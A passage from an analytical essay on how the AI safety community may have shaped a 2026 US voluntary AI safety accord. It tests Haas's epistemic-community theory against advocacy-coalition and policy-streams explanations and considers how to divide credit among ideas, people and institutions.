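The 2026 accord is harder to explain. In June Trump signed an order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. A voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models accompanied it. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.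 In early December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The form of the accord fits the theory of advocacy coalitions. At the launch, Vance emphasised that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Officials had changed their method by accepting outside checks, but they kept their core belief in voluntary cooperation.

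The timing of AI safety's influence fits the policy streams model. The Singapore Consensus notes that some prominent AI incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and knew how to mitigate. Such incidents could have opened a new window for old proposals, but they could also have made officials uncertain enough to consult experts again, as Haas would expect.

The use of independent auditors is poor evidence of the AI safety community's influence, because officials could have taken the idea from several sources. Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed independent assessment in 2023, but the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose main concerns included discrimination and bias, had already called for independent audits in 2022. Companies have also used outside auditors for their accounts for more than a century.

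To distinguish the theories, an analyst would need to know who advised the White House and when. If safety researchers explained the incidents to officials who had no settled view, and those officials then changed their plans, Haas's theory would explain events best. If the officials wanted a voluntary scheme from the start and looked for experts to fill in the details, the advocacy coalition theory would explain them better. The policy streams theory would gain support if people with no ties to AI safety had found the audit proposal and promoted it.

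Little of this is public. In September an alliance of advocates asked Trump in a letter to publish the June framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to keeping the process confidential, which suggests that at least some outside advocates had little part in it. The choice of auditors will not settle the question either, because companies may hire safety researchers who had nothing to do with the accord if few other people can do the work.

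### One cause or three

Haas recommends identifying a community's members and beliefs, tracing what the members did, and working out which plausible outcomes they prevented. The analyst should then compare governments where the community was active with those where it was not, and the same government before and after the community became active. Done well, this can show when the community as a whole made a difference.

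Removing the whole community removes its ideas, people and institutions together, so this test cannot show how to divide the credit among them. The hypothetical reporting clause would fail whether it needed all three or only one. A funder could therefore have proof that the community mattered and still not know whether its ideas, people or institutions had been replaceable.

Defenders can answer that the contributions of ideas, people and institutions cannot be separated, because the combination is the real cause. Haas writes that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", and that a community cannot be reduced to the ideas it promotes. Its members also choose which ideas to pass on and how to present them. In AI safety, forums and career advisers help to shape people's beliefs and find them jobs, and those people then produce the field's ideas and run its institutions. Asking what the ideas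 would have done without the community may make no more sense than asking how much of Lewontin's wall is due to the mortar.

This is a good defence when the channels worked only in combination. Assessing them together also suits some decisions. For example, someone who wants to establish AI safety research in a country that has none will probably have to pay for training, jobs and organisations together, and can reasonably judge the result as a whole.

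People sometimes leave an institution and take their ideas with them, as the AI governance researchers did when they left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their own centre. By then the institute was replaceable, even if the people and ideas were not. A funder choosing between the institute and the new centre would have needed to know that.

It is also unclear who belongs to the AI safety community. If Buchanan was a member, the community had a member in government before RAND testified, and the 2023 order was partly its own work. If he was a national security specialist who happened to agree with the community, it had found a receptive official. The funding of his former think tank suggests that he was a member, while his published argument, about competition between countries, suggests that he was a national security specialist.

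An analyst who counts everyone who helped the community as a member will always find that it was influential. The analyst can avoid this by listing the members from publications and jobs that predate the decision, before looking at who took part in it. Even then, two careful analysts could disagree about whether Buchanan was a member, and so about how much of the order the community was responsible for.
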